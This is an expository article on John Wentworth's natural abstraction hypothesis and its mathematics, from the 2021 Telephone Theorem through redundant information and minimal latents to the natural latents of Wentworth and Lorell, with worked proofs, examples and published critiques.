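# Formalizing natural abstractions: from information at a distance to natural latents

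## The 2021 hypothesis and the Telephone Theorem

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most physical systems have small summaries containing everything about them that matters far away. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), set out the hypothesis on 6 April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that also announced a project to test it.

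The standard example is a gas in a sealed box. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and velocity. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any existing uncertainty, so even a very good measurement of the starting positions soon becomes useless for predicting later ones. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay fixed. Those three numbers are about as useful for predicting the gas's behaviour an hour from now as any measured list of positions and velocities.

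Wentworth argues that pressure is a natural summary even for someone who wants to know where one particular particle is. The usual variables summarize, to a very good approximation, the information that the earlier state of the gas gives about its later state, including the later position of that particle. Wentworth was replying to Martín Soto, who had suggested that pressure seems useless to such a person, so this choice of summary might depend on what the observer cares about. Soto (2024) published the conversation as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*.

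Wentworth's interest came from AI alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly about the quantum states that make them up, so anyone specifying human values in physical terms has to explain what a tree is. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system will have learned approximately the human concept of a tree anyway, and researchers can define that concept precisely.

### The April 2021 plan

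Wentworth split the hypothesis into sub-claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself can hold all the information relevant far away. The experiment is to simulate something realistic in low-level detail and count how many variables the distant information needs.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The experiment uses the same sort of simulation, but the researcher checks whether the summaries that come out are ones a person would recognize.
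- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Here the researcher trains a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, and then looks for those abstractions inside the trained system.

Wentworth regarded the first two as empirical claims. He planned to approach convergence more by proving theorems, using experiments to find out which theorems were worth proving. The end product would be an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard format. Researchers could then run it on the real world and see whether it returned human concepts.

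An early objection to human-compatibility came from a commenter on Wentworth's later project update, who argued that if everyday concepts were already the natural summaries of the world, science would be easy, and it is notoriously hard. The commenter suggested the weaker claim that some subset of the natural abstractions is compatible with human thought. That seems right. The objection counts against the word "exactly" in Wentworth's original wording, but tables and trees could still be among the natural summaries even though physicists had to discover most of the concepts in physics.

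The immediate obstacle was computation. The direct way to find out what one patch of a chair reveals about a distant patch is to add up the probabilities of every possible state of everything in between. A hundred intermediate variables with two states each would give 2^100 terms, or about 10^30. The general problem is #P-complete, a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP-complete ones. The answer is also hard to write down, as Wentworth noted in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (September 2021), because an explicit table of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of patches it covers.

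Wentworth first tried linear systems with Gaussian noise, which can be analyzed with ordinary matrix operations. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), he took a random network of 50,000 variables and found that the information shared by two distant regions of about 110 variables each fit into at most seven or eight variables, and probably about three. The method did not extend to chaotic systems, because a linear approximation describes only a small region, which is not enough to tell which information chaos will destroy.

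### Information, chains and blankets

The theorem that came out of the next few months uses a handful of standard ideas from information theory. Entropy, H(X), is the average uncertainty about a variable X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, and mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

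I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It comes out the same with X and Y exchanged, and it is never negative.

Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and whispers the result to Bob, who mishears one time in ten. Bob started with 1 bit of uncertainty and now has 0.47, so what he heard carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Bob passes on what he heard to Carol, who also mishears one time in ten. Carol's version is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. If every later listener mishears at the same rate, what the tenth one hears carries less than 0.01 bits.

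Carol's version depends on Ann's coin only through Bob, so anyone who knows what Bob heard learns nothing more about the coin by asking Carol. Statisticians call this conditional independence. X and Y are independent given Z when P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z) P(Y|Z), or equivalently when the mutual information I(X;Y|Z), computed with Z already known, is zero. The whispering line is a Markov chain, written M_0 → M_1 → M_2 and so on, in which every variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

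To apply the game of Telephone to physics, Wentworth used Markov blankets. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* traces the concept to the study of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once their values are known, makes everything on one side of it independent of everything on the other. Textbooks usually define the blanket of a single variable as its parents, its children and the children's other parents. Wentworth prefers to draw a line through the diagram. Each arrow carries the value of the variable at its tail, so if the line cuts every arrow between two regions, the values on the cut arrows are the only channel between them. His example is a box that someone closes at one time and opens later. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the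 contents when the box is closed and when it is opened.

Blankets can be nested. If a toaster is at one end of a kitchen and a thermometer is at the other, whatever the thermometer registers about the toaster has passed through every layer of air in between, because physical influences are local. Each layer is a blanket around the toaster and everything else inside that layer, and the layers in order form a Markov chain. Small random air currents destroy some of the information along the way, but the drop in temperature with distance doesn't if it is predictable, because an observer can correct for it.

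### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth published the result on 31 August 2021 as *The Telephone Theorem*, after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. Take a Markov chain M_0 → M_1 → M_2 → ... and define

f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 | M_n)

The quantity f_n(M_n) is the probability distribution that someone who has seen only layer n should assign to the original message, M_0. The theorem has two parts. First, f_n(M_n) contains everything that layer n reveals about M_0. Second, f_n(M_n) converges as n grows, so neighbouring layers far along the chain give nearly the same distribution. Wentworth calls the equation f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) a deterministic constraint, and describes information at a distance as what such constraints carry in the limit.

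The proof needs the mutual information to be finite at the start. It goes as follows.

1. Information about M_0 never increases along the chain. Count the information that layers n and n+1 jointly carry about M_0, once taking layer n first and once taking layer n+1 first:

   I(M_0;M_n) + I(M_0;M_{n+1}|M_n) = I(M_0;M_{n+1}) + I(M_0;M_n|M_{n+1})

   The second term on the left is zero, because in a Markov chain layer n+1 adds nothing once layer n is known. So

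   I(M_0;M_n) − I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n|M_{n+1}) ≥ 0

2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must converge, so the losses from one layer to the next shrink towards zero.

3. Suppose a step loses exactly nothing. Then I(M_0;M_n|M_{n+1}) = 0, and M_0 is independent of layer n given layer n+1. By the Markov property it is also independent of layer n+1 given layer n. The distribution P(M_0|M_n,M_{n+1}) therefore equals both P(M_0|M_n) and P(M_0|M_{n+1}), so those two are equal to each other for every pair of values that can occur together. That is the constraint f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}).

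4. Nothing is lost by keeping f_n(M_n) and discarding the rest of M_n. Gather all the values of M_n that lead to the same distribution p over M_0. Someone who knows only that M_n is somewhere in this group must average over its members, and the average of identical distributions is p again.

5. Real chains may lose a little at every step forever. The loss in step 1 is equal to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between f_n(M_n) and f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}), a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is zero only when they coincide. The same identity holds between layer n and any later layer, however distant. Once the mutual information is close to its limit, all the later distributions must therefore lie close to one another, and the sequence converges.

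Wentworth's proof covered exact conservation (steps 3 and 4). Leon Lang wrote it out rigorously for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. The limiting case in step 5 remained unproved until *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), which stated it as convergence in probability and proved it for discrete and continuous variables.

In the whispering line, f_n is the probability of heads given what the nth listener heard. It is 0.9 or 0.1 for Bob and 0.82 or 0.18 for Carol. Further down the line it approaches 0.5 whatever the listener heard, the same as for someone who heard nothing. If Ann had whispered a sentence instead, and each listener garbled the words but always kept their number, f_n would converge to a distribution that still depended on the number of words. In the box of gas, the layers are snapshots at successive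 times, and the only information that lasts is what can be inferred from the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

Wentworth had found the conservation argument of steps 3 and 4 some months earlier but dropped it because he thought it applied only to deterministic systems. He returned to it when he noticed that nested blankets force the mutual information towards a limit. Part of the appeal was practical, since finding a quantity that two layers share means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than summing over 10^30 states. Physicists already describe a gas in equilibrium by the quantities it conserves over time, and the theorem extends that idea to quantities conserved over distance in any direction.

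However, the f_n in the proof is the conditional distribution P(M_0|M_n), which was intractable to compute in the first place. The theorem helps in practice only if someone can find the energy, or whatever plays the same role, another way. Commenting on the post under the heading *Uncharitable Summary*, Lang guessed that Wentworth really wanted to replace the conditional probabilities with things like temperature or the length of a message, and wrote that he had no idea how to find such quantities in general.

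### Information without exact agreement

Wentworth's most instructive example has no exact constraint. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, and then repeats the process with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Layer n consists of 2^n strings.

Consider the average length in each layer. The average of layer n equals the average of layer n−1 plus the average of 2^n fresh errors, and the average of 2^n independent errors has variance s²/2^n. Adding up the layers, the average of layer n differs from the original length by an error with variance

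s²(1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2^n) = s²(1 − 1/2^n)

which tends to s². All the strings in a layer stand in the same relation to the original, so with normal errors the plain average contains everything the layer reveals about the original length. Someone who measures every string in a very late layer therefore knows the original length about as well as someone who was handed one direct copy of it. Had each string been copied only once per round, the error variance would have been n times s², growing without limit, and the information would have drained away as it does in the whispering line. Copying twice saves it.

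Yet the chance that any two layers have exactly the same average is zero. The averages of layers n and n+1 differ by an error with standard deviation s/√(2^(n+1)). If s is one millimetre, the typical difference is about 0.02 millimetres between layers 10 and 11 and less than a thousandth of a millimetre between layers 20 and 21.

Wentworth discussed this in the post, under the heading "The Big Loophole", but it is easy to miss. In the appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that "deterministic in the limit" means that the size of the disagreement between f_n(M_n) and f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) shrinks. The obvious reading, that the probability of the two being equal approaches one, is wrong, because that probability can be zero at every n. They also point to Wentworth's September 2021 update, which left out the loophole and summarized the theorem as showing that information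 is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". Taken literally, that summary is false for the strings, where approximate agreement carries information over any number of layers.

Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit is, like this one, an average in which independent errors cancel out, but he had no proof.

### How much the theorem shows

Lang's summary was "uncharitable" because it reduced the theorem to two remarks. The first is that to predict M_0 from M_n, it is enough to keep the conditional distribution of M_0 given M_n. The second is that information loss cannot continue forever, so the uncertainty about M_0 eventually stabilizes. Lang called the first remark tautological and the mathematics as a whole "pretty tautological", but added that he had not found the proof trivial and that tautologies can have interesting structure. It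 is hard to disagree, since the short proof uses nothing about physics beyond the existence of a chain. The substance has to come from facts about the system under study, such as that collisions scramble velocities but conserve energy.

The objection that matters most for the hypothesis is that the Telephone Theorem does not guarantee a small summary. Abstractability requires a summary much smaller than the system, and Wentworth at times cited the theorem as a reason to expect one, writing that distant parts of a large system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary". Chan, Lang and Jenner reply in the appendix that the theorem holds just as well for a chain that preserves everything. If each layer is a perfect copy of a million-bit file, f_n is as detailed as the file at every layer. Starlight comes fairly close to this case, since it can cross light-years of nearly empty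 space with little loss. The theorem therefore supports abstractability only if most information is lost in most systems, which is an empirical premise that the 2021 mathematics does not establish.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long a chain must be for its conclusion to hold approximately, because the conclusion concerns a limit and every real chain is finite. The first two steps of the proof do give a crude bound. If layer 1 carries 2 bits about the original, then at most twenty of the next thousand steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more. But the bound doesn't show where those twenty steps fall, or whether the information still present at a distance of practical interest will last. In his 2023 reply to the critique, Wentworth agreed that "finite approximations are clearly the right way to go" and explained that he had not yet known how best to handle them.

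Another difficulty, also raised in Lang's comment, is that the theorem seems to summarize the wrong system. It fixes M_0 as the thing to predict and moves the observer outward, so f_n summarizes the distant layer. The hypothesis concerns a summary of the nearby system that can be used to predict many different distant things. In the string example, the theorem reduces a thousand strings to a single average, but it doesn't show that any information about the string they came from can be discarded.

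Another reader of the post questioned whether the world resembles the game of Telephone. People who mishear something can ask again a week later, and an insight that everyone has forgotten can come back and end up in a book. Information would then vanish from some layers and reappear in later ones, which is impossible in a true Markov chain, by step 1. If Carol can go back and ask Ann, then Ann's memory is one of the paths from the coin to Carol, and a line that cuts only through Bob is not a blanket. The theorem still holds, but choosing the layers takes a lot of work, because in a world with memories and libraries a proper blanket may have to include a great deal.

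Even when the layers are proper blankets, they can be drawn in many ways. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Daniel Filan gave the example of a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out The Simpsons and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Blankets drawn outward along the first beam preserve the cartoon, while those along the second preserve the heart rates. Wentworth agreed that each direction may give a different abstraction. Each sequence of blankets around a system then has its own summary, and in September 2021 he had listed as an open question whether these summaries could be compressed into one. By early 2022 he had a definition that requires no blankets, based on redundant information, which is information that many parts of a system share.

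## Redundant information and minimal latents, 2022 to mid-2023

Wentworth's earlier approach gave a separate summary for each way of drawing Markov blankets in a system. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (February 2022), he dropped the blankets and looked for information that many parts of the system share.

The main example is a spinning gear. Averaging the velocities of a hundred or so atoms in a tiny patch of its surface gives a reasonable estimate of the gear's rotation speed, and any other patch would work as well. But the vibration of a single atom can't be estimated from a patch on the far side.

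Information that the patches share should survive the loss of any one of them, and Wentworth turned this into a procedure. Start with variables X_1, ..., X_n and their joint distribution P, and write X^0 for the starting values. Pick one variable, discard its value, and draw a new one from

P(X_i | all the other variables)

The process then repeats this step many times, picking another variable each time. X^t denotes the values after t steps, and X^∞ the values after arbitrarily many. The redundant information is whatever information X^∞ still contains about the starting values, X^0, and its amount is I(X^0; X^∞). If the variables are the genomes of a thousand people, a redrawn genome will match the others wherever they all agree. Where a tenth of the others have a mutation, the redrawn genome will have it with a probability of about a tenth.

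All of this is a calculation with probabilities and doesn't change the gear itself. One commenter on the post worried that the probabilities must then belong to some observer, which would make the abstractions depend on the observer too. In reply to a different comment, Wentworth described the work as taking place in a "God's eye" model of the world, and planned to return later to what an agent inside that world could learn.

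### What resampling forgets

This procedure is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Statisticians want the samples to quickly stop depending on the starting point, but Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting point that is lost slowly.

Strictly speaking, X^∞ usually carries no information about X^0. If the number of variables is finite and no combination of values has probability zero, the distribution of X^t converges to P from any start, so I(X^0; X^∞) = 0. In large models, however, convergence can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and much of the information about X^0 survives any practical run. Wentworth therefore worked with infinitely many variables. This raises the question of whether the number of variables or the number of steps goes to infinity first.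 He handled that question "mainly by ignoring" it and hoping that a mathematician would tidy it up.

In a system as small as two variables, only a quantity on which both agree with certainty survives repeated resampling. Take a fair coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, the sampler can redraw the coin from the record and the record from the coin forever, and both keep their original values. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redrawn value agrees with the other variable with probability 0.9, so the correlation between them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When the two take turns, each resampling multiplies the correlation with the original value by 0.8. After 100 resamplings it is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion.

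With many variables, approximate agreement can last a long time. Suppose a stick has length L, and n people measure it independently, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Assume nothing else is known about L. One round of resampling then has two parts:

1. The sampler redraws L given the measurements. The new L differs from their average by an error with variance s²/n.
2. The sampler redraws every measurement given the new L. Their new average differs from L by another error with variance s²/n.

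Each round therefore adds 2s²/n to the variance. After T rounds the average has drifted by about

s√(2T/n)

With a million measurements, each with an error of one millimetre, the drift after 100 rounds is about 0.014 millimetres. After a million rounds it is 1.4 millimetres, so the average is then worse than a single fresh measurement of the original stick. Nothing about the stick survives if T goes to infinity before n, whereas the average survives perfectly if n goes first. Neither limit is quite right for a real system, so it makes more sense to ask how long a quantity lasts.

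Resampling one variable at a time also counts some uninteresting information as redundant. In the appendix to their critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine a system that contains two copies of every variable. When one copy is resampled, the other copy determines its value, so all the information in the system counts as redundant. The natural fix is to resample several variables at once, so that only widely shared information is preserved, but this requires choosing how many to resample.

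### Two theorems and a failed proof

Wentworth claimed two theorems about resampling. He aimed for "physics-level rigor" and expected the proofs to contain subtle errors that a mathematician could patch.

The locality theorem applies to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours, like the chunks of metal in a gear. The distribution of such a system "factors over a graph", which means roughly that each variable is independent of the rest once its neighbours are known. Wentworth claimed that if P(X) factors over some graph, then P(X^∞ | X^0) factors over the same graph. For the gear, this would mean that someone who knows the rotation speed can study one chunk's vibrations by looking only at adjacent chunks.

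The other result, which Wentworth called the Resampler Telephone Theorem, was the one he was after. Let F(X^0) be a summary that contains everything X^0 reveals about X^∞. Then for any infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping Markov blankets B_1, B_2, ...,

I(B_1; B_n | F(X)) → 0 as n grows

A single F now works for every sequence of blankets. In Filan's example of the house with two antennas, F would contain both the cartoon and the heart rates.

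The proof applies the Telephone argument to the distribution P(X^∞ | X^0). By the locality theorem, blankets in the original system are still blankets under this distribution, so only quantities that have the same value in neighbouring blankets can carry information over long distances. Resampling cannot change such a quantity, because while the sampler redraws a variable in one blanket, the next blanket still fixes the value. X^0 therefore determines the quantity, and given its value, distant blankets carry no further information about each other.

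Part of this does not need the locality theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch an informal argument that each Telephone summary is a function of F, using only the fact that the other blankets retain the summary's value. But F contains much more than any one Telephone summary, and conditioning on extra information can create dependence as well as remove it. For example, two dice thrown separately are independent, but they become dependent once their total is known. The locality theorem was needed to rule out such cases.

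Its proof sketch combined three observations. After a long run, one more resampling leaves the distribution unchanged. Redrawing a variable requires only its neighbours. Given the state just before a step, the result doesn't depend on the original X^0. It seems to follow that, given X^0, each variable depends on the rest only through its neighbours, and the Hammersley–Clifford theorem turns that into a factorization.

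By March 2023 Wentworth had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that this proof was incorrect. One weak point in the sketch is its use of the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. In a finite system, that assumption already guarantees that resampling conserves nothing.

### The hoped-for link with exponential families

The failure also damaged a plan for making abstractions computable. Even if a system has a small summary, the distribution of all its details given that summary could be too complicated to work with. Wentworth hoped to show that this distribution usually has a simple form, and he already had a theorem that seemed suited to proving it.

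The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns statistical estimation. Someone who wants the mean and variance of a normal distribution can throw away the samples and keep two numbers, the sample mean and the sample variance, however many samples there were. The theorem identifies when this is possible. For independent samples from the same distribution with parameters Θ, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

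P(X|Θ) = exp( f(Θ) · Σ g(X_i) ) × Π h(X_i) / Z(Θ)

Here Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to one, and the summary is the sum Σ g(X_i). For the normal distribution, g(x) = (x, x²), so the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares are enough.

In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth extended the theorem to variables that are neither independent nor identically distributed, provided that they form a sparse network. A limited number of exceptions need not fit the exponential-family form. If the summary has D dimensions and no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit built from simple logic gates, k is about 6, so a ten-dimensional summary of a million variables would leave fewer than 360 exceptions. Chan, Lang and Jenner later wrote out a formal proof but left some regularity conditions unsettled. These conditions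 are needed because a sufficiently irregular function can encode any list of numbers as a single number, which would make the summary's dimension meaningless.

*Maxent and Abstractions* (May 2022) set out how to apply the theorem to resampling. X^∞ replaces the data, X^0 replaces the parameters, and the conserved quantities F are the summary. Apart from the exceptions, the details of a system given its abstractions would then follow a maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out distribution with certain averages held fixed. Physicists describe a gas at a given temperature in the same way. In February, Wentworth had estimated that the theorem and the locality results together would reduce the number of operations needed to compute abstractions to roughly the cube of the number of variables.

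The substitution requires F to be low-dimensional and X^∞ given X^0 to still form a sparse network. Nobody had shown that F is low-dimensional. The sparsity condition is the locality theorem, so it was left unproven when that theorem's proof failed. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he had no further evidence for the maximum-entropy result in the stated form and put the chance that it was false at 80%. The generalized theorem is unaffected, but its relevance to abstraction is now unclear.

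*Maxent and Abstractions* also offered a more direct argument from the Telephone Theorem. Passing a message from layer to layer mixes distributions, which tends to raise entropy until only the conserved averages limit it. Wentworth called the argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result numerically on small systems. The argument follows information in only one direction, so it cannot show that the conserved quantities are sums over small local pieces, which would make them easy to compute.

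### Minimal latents

In December 2022 Wentworth approached the problem from the learner's side. Toddlers can recognize apples after hearing the word applied to one to three apples. There are far too many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples for three examples to pick one out, so the child must already have something like the category before hearing the word. Wentworth asked which categories different learners could be expected to share.

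A learner who sees many trees can explain what they have in common with a latent, a variable Λ that makes the individual trees independent:

P(X_1, ..., X_n | Λ) = P(X_1|Λ) × ... × P(X_n|Λ)

This condition alone is too easy to meet. A complete list of facts about every tree would satisfy it, because no dependence is left once everything is known. Wentworth therefore asked for the latent that contains the least information. A minimal latent Λ* satisfies the condition, and any other latent Λ that satisfies it already contains everything Λ* reveals about the trees. This can be written as the Markov chain Λ* → Λ → X.

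Resampling preserves the information about a minimal latent Λ*. All the variables except X_i together form a latent that trivially satisfies the independence condition, because only X_i remains uncertain once they are known. Since Λ* is minimal, everything it reveals about the system must be present in those other variables. The sampler can therefore discard X_i and redraw it from the others without losing information about Λ*. The same holds for every i and every later step, so Λ* can contain only redundant information.

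Such a latent seldom exists. For example, a coin of unknown bias is tossed a thousand times. The tosses are independent given the bias, but 999 tosses determine the bias only approximately and the last toss adds a little more information about it, so the bias is not minimal. No other variable is a minimal latent either. Every sequence of tosses has positive probability, so resampling eventually erases all information about the original tosses, and a minimal latent would have to contain no information about them. Such a variable could not make the tosses independent, because they are not independent to begin with.

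Exact minimal latents do not always exist, so Wentworth loosened the definition for infinite systems. Given Λ, any finite group of variables now had to be approximately independent of all but finitely many of the others. The looser definition suits the concept of a tree better, since two oaks resemble each other in ways that the general concept does not capture. It also removes the problem of duplicates, because Λ* must now be recoverable after any finite group of variables is removed, and so cannot include a quirk that only two trees share.

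Wentworth argued that a minimal latent in this looser sense always exists for systems in which each variable has a bounded number of neighbours. But the argument used the Resampler Telephone Theorem, so it also depended on the locality theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner asked for a proof that minimal latents exist in some large and realistic setting, to show that the theory was not "empty". Wentworth counted the agreement between information at a distance, redundancy and minimal latents as one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence. The agreement is encouraging, but the only part with a clean argument is the claim that minimal latents contain only redundant information, and that claim is of limited use until someone shows that minimal latents exist.

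### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth's next result, *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), avoided infinite limits. It again starts from a network of variables and a Gibbs sampler, with X^0 drawn from the system's distribution P. The sampler runs for a finite number of steps, T. At each step it may redraw many variables at once, as long as no two are adjacent, and it redraws each one given its neighbours. The output X^T also has distribution P, so it can stand for the original system. The theorem is that any regions of X^T at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given X^0.

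Wentworth proved the Lightcone Theorem by imagining a sampler that never changes the variables at distance T from a region, then showing that within T steps this difference cannot reach either the region or variables at least 2T links away from it. A commenter suggested a simpler proof. Each step lets a variable be affected only by its immediate neighbours, so after T steps, the random draws that affected a region all lie within T links of it. Two regions 2T links apart therefore share no draws, and they are independent given X^0. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything a signal from it could reach.

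Another commenter found the theorem obvious and doubted that it had much to do with abstraction, since it seemed to discard only information that could never have mattered. Wentworth agreed that it was "pretty obvious once you see it", but replied that the useful loss of information happens inside the sampler, which destroys most of the information in X^0 on the way to X^T. He therefore proposed the distribution P(X^T | X^0) as the latent, which keeps only the part of X^0 that still matters after T steps.

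The theorem does not guarantee that that part is small. At T = 0 the sampler has changed nothing, so the latent is the whole system. With a larger T the sampler can discard more information, but the guarantee then covers only regions that are further apart. Wentworth listed two open problems, how to approximate the latent and how to represent it efficiently, and hoped that a version of the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem would help with both. By then he no longer thought the maximum-entropy form of 2022 would work.

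### "Basically proven"

The size of the summary had been a problem from the start. At the end of *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth returned to abstractability, the claim that small summaries are enough at a distance. He wrote, "I think this claim is now basically proven", assuming that the proofs held up and the loopholes were not critical. In the same paragraph he listed the remaining work, including the "dimension" of the summary, which the theorems had not yet addressed.

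But abstractability is a claim about dimension. A commenter on the post noted that Wentworth had assumed F without trying to show that a low-dimensional one exists in any realistic setting. The commenter added that I(X^0; X^∞) may well be infinite in an infinite system, which gives little reason to expect a small summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that the universe has small summaries at large distances, but saw no support for this in either the Telephone Theorem or the resampling theorems.

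In his reply to the critique, Wentworth admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had made too strong a claim. For a while, he had treated deterministic constraints as practically the same as low-dimensional ones, based on intuitions from physics, but in hindsight he thought this was arguably not true in general. In a comment on *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, he added that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations".

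## Natural latents, 2023 to 2026

By mid-2023 Wentworth still had no simple way to check whether a proposed summary of a finite system was a good one. In December 2023 he and his collaborator David Lorell published a check in *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023). It consists of two conditions on a latent Λ. With two observables, X_1 and X_2, they are:

- Mediation: X_1 and X_2 are independent given Λ. The error is I(X_1;X_2|Λ), the number of bits that the observables still share given Λ.
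- Redundancy: given X_2, X_1 adds no information about Λ, and given X_1, X_2 adds none. The errors are I(Λ;X_1|X_2) and I(Λ;X_2|X_1).

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, mediation and redundancy, exactly or to within a stated error. For two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, Λ could be the temperature and pressure. Someone who knows these two numbers learns almost nothing about one chunk's molecules by examining the other, so Λ mediates. Either chunk alone is enough to measure both numbers precisely, so Λ is redundant.

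The 2023 redundancy condition allows a latent to contain irrelevant noise. If temperature and pressure form a natural latent, so do temperature, pressure and the roll of an unrelated die, since neither chunk adds anything about the die. In July 2024 *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) proposed a stricter kind of latent that the observables nearly determine. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, built their theorems on a strict condition of this kind:

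H(Λ|X_i) ≤ ε for each i

Anyone who sees a single observable can then work out Λ almost completely. The two versions are related by

H(Λ|X_2) = I(Λ;X_1|X_2) + H(Λ|X_1,X_2)

The first term on the right is the 2023 error. The second is the uncertainty about Λ that remains given both observables, and the die roll contributes to it. Latents that meet only the 2023 condition are called stochastic, and those that meet the strict condition are called deterministic.

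The versions differ more when there are many observables. The 2023 condition required only that all the observables but one give the same information about Λ as the full set. The bias of a die meets this condition over a thousand rolls, since 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as 1,000. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the rolls must be grouped into large batches to meet the 2025 condition, with each batch counting as one observable.

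### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem concerns two latents. Suppose Λ mediates between X_1 and X_2, and Λ' is redundant. Then Λ determines Λ', up to the errors in those conditions:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X_1;X_2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X_1) + H(Λ'|X_2)

Λ must contain anything that X_1 and X_2 have in common, or X_1 and X_2 would still be dependent given Λ. Both variables contain Λ', so Λ must contain it too. The paper proves this by manipulating diagrams of Bayesian networks, but it also follows from a few lines of algebra.

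1. Split the uncertainty about Λ' into the part that X_1 would remove and the part that would remain:

   H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X_1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X_1)

   Extra knowledge cannot raise the average uncertainty, so the last term is at most H(Λ'|X_1).

2. Λ' and X_2 together carry at least as much information about X_1 as Λ' does alone, so

   I(Λ';X_1|Λ) ≤ I(X_1;X_2|Λ) + I(Λ';X_1|Λ,X_2)

3. X_1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ' than there is, so the last term in step 2 is at most H(Λ'|X_2). Adding up the pieces gives the bound.

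A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant latent. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. If all their errors are at most ε, the uncertainty about one given the other is at most 3ε.

Wentworth called the smallest mediator a minimal latent in 2022. The new theorem holds for systems of any size, and its error bound can be computed, but it doesn't show that natural latents exist.

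Under the looser 2023 condition, the theorem must also assume that the two latents are related only through the observables. Without this assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose Λ includes a random coin flip, and Λ' records whether that flip matches some detail of X_1. On its own, Λ' looks like pure noise, so it passes the 2023 redundancy test. Combined with Λ, it reveals the detail, which Λ alone does not contain. The strict condition excludes such cases because the observables do not determine Λ'.

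### Two batches of coin flips

The paper's worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. X_1 is the first 1,000 flips and X_2 is the next 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias.

For the redundant latent, the paper uses the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails was more common. The first batch determines it exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Allowing an error of that size for both batches gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median given the bias. Since the first batch's error is zero, the inequality above gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits, so this bound is quite tight.

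But the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median can account for at most one of them. Even given that both batches have a majority of heads, they are still strongly dependent, since if one has 900 heads, the other probably has about 900 too.

The exact bias has the opposite problem. It is a perfect mediator, but after one batch an observer's uncertainty about it has a width proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the batch. A second batch of the same size shrinks that width by a factor of √2, and this is worth

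log₂ √2 = 0.5 bits

The answer is the same for batches of a thousand or a billion flips. Larger batches make the 2023 redundancy error smaller relative to the total information a batch carries about the bias, which keeps growing, from about 4.4 bits for 1,000 flips to 9.4 bits for a million. But that error never falls below about half a bit. Under the strict condition, the error is infinite, because no finite number of flips determines every digit of the bias.

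Treating each flip as its own observable doesn't solve this. The thousandth flip adds less than a thousandth of a bit about the bias, but the theorem's error bound grows with the number of observables, which cancels most of the gain. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large batches for this reason.

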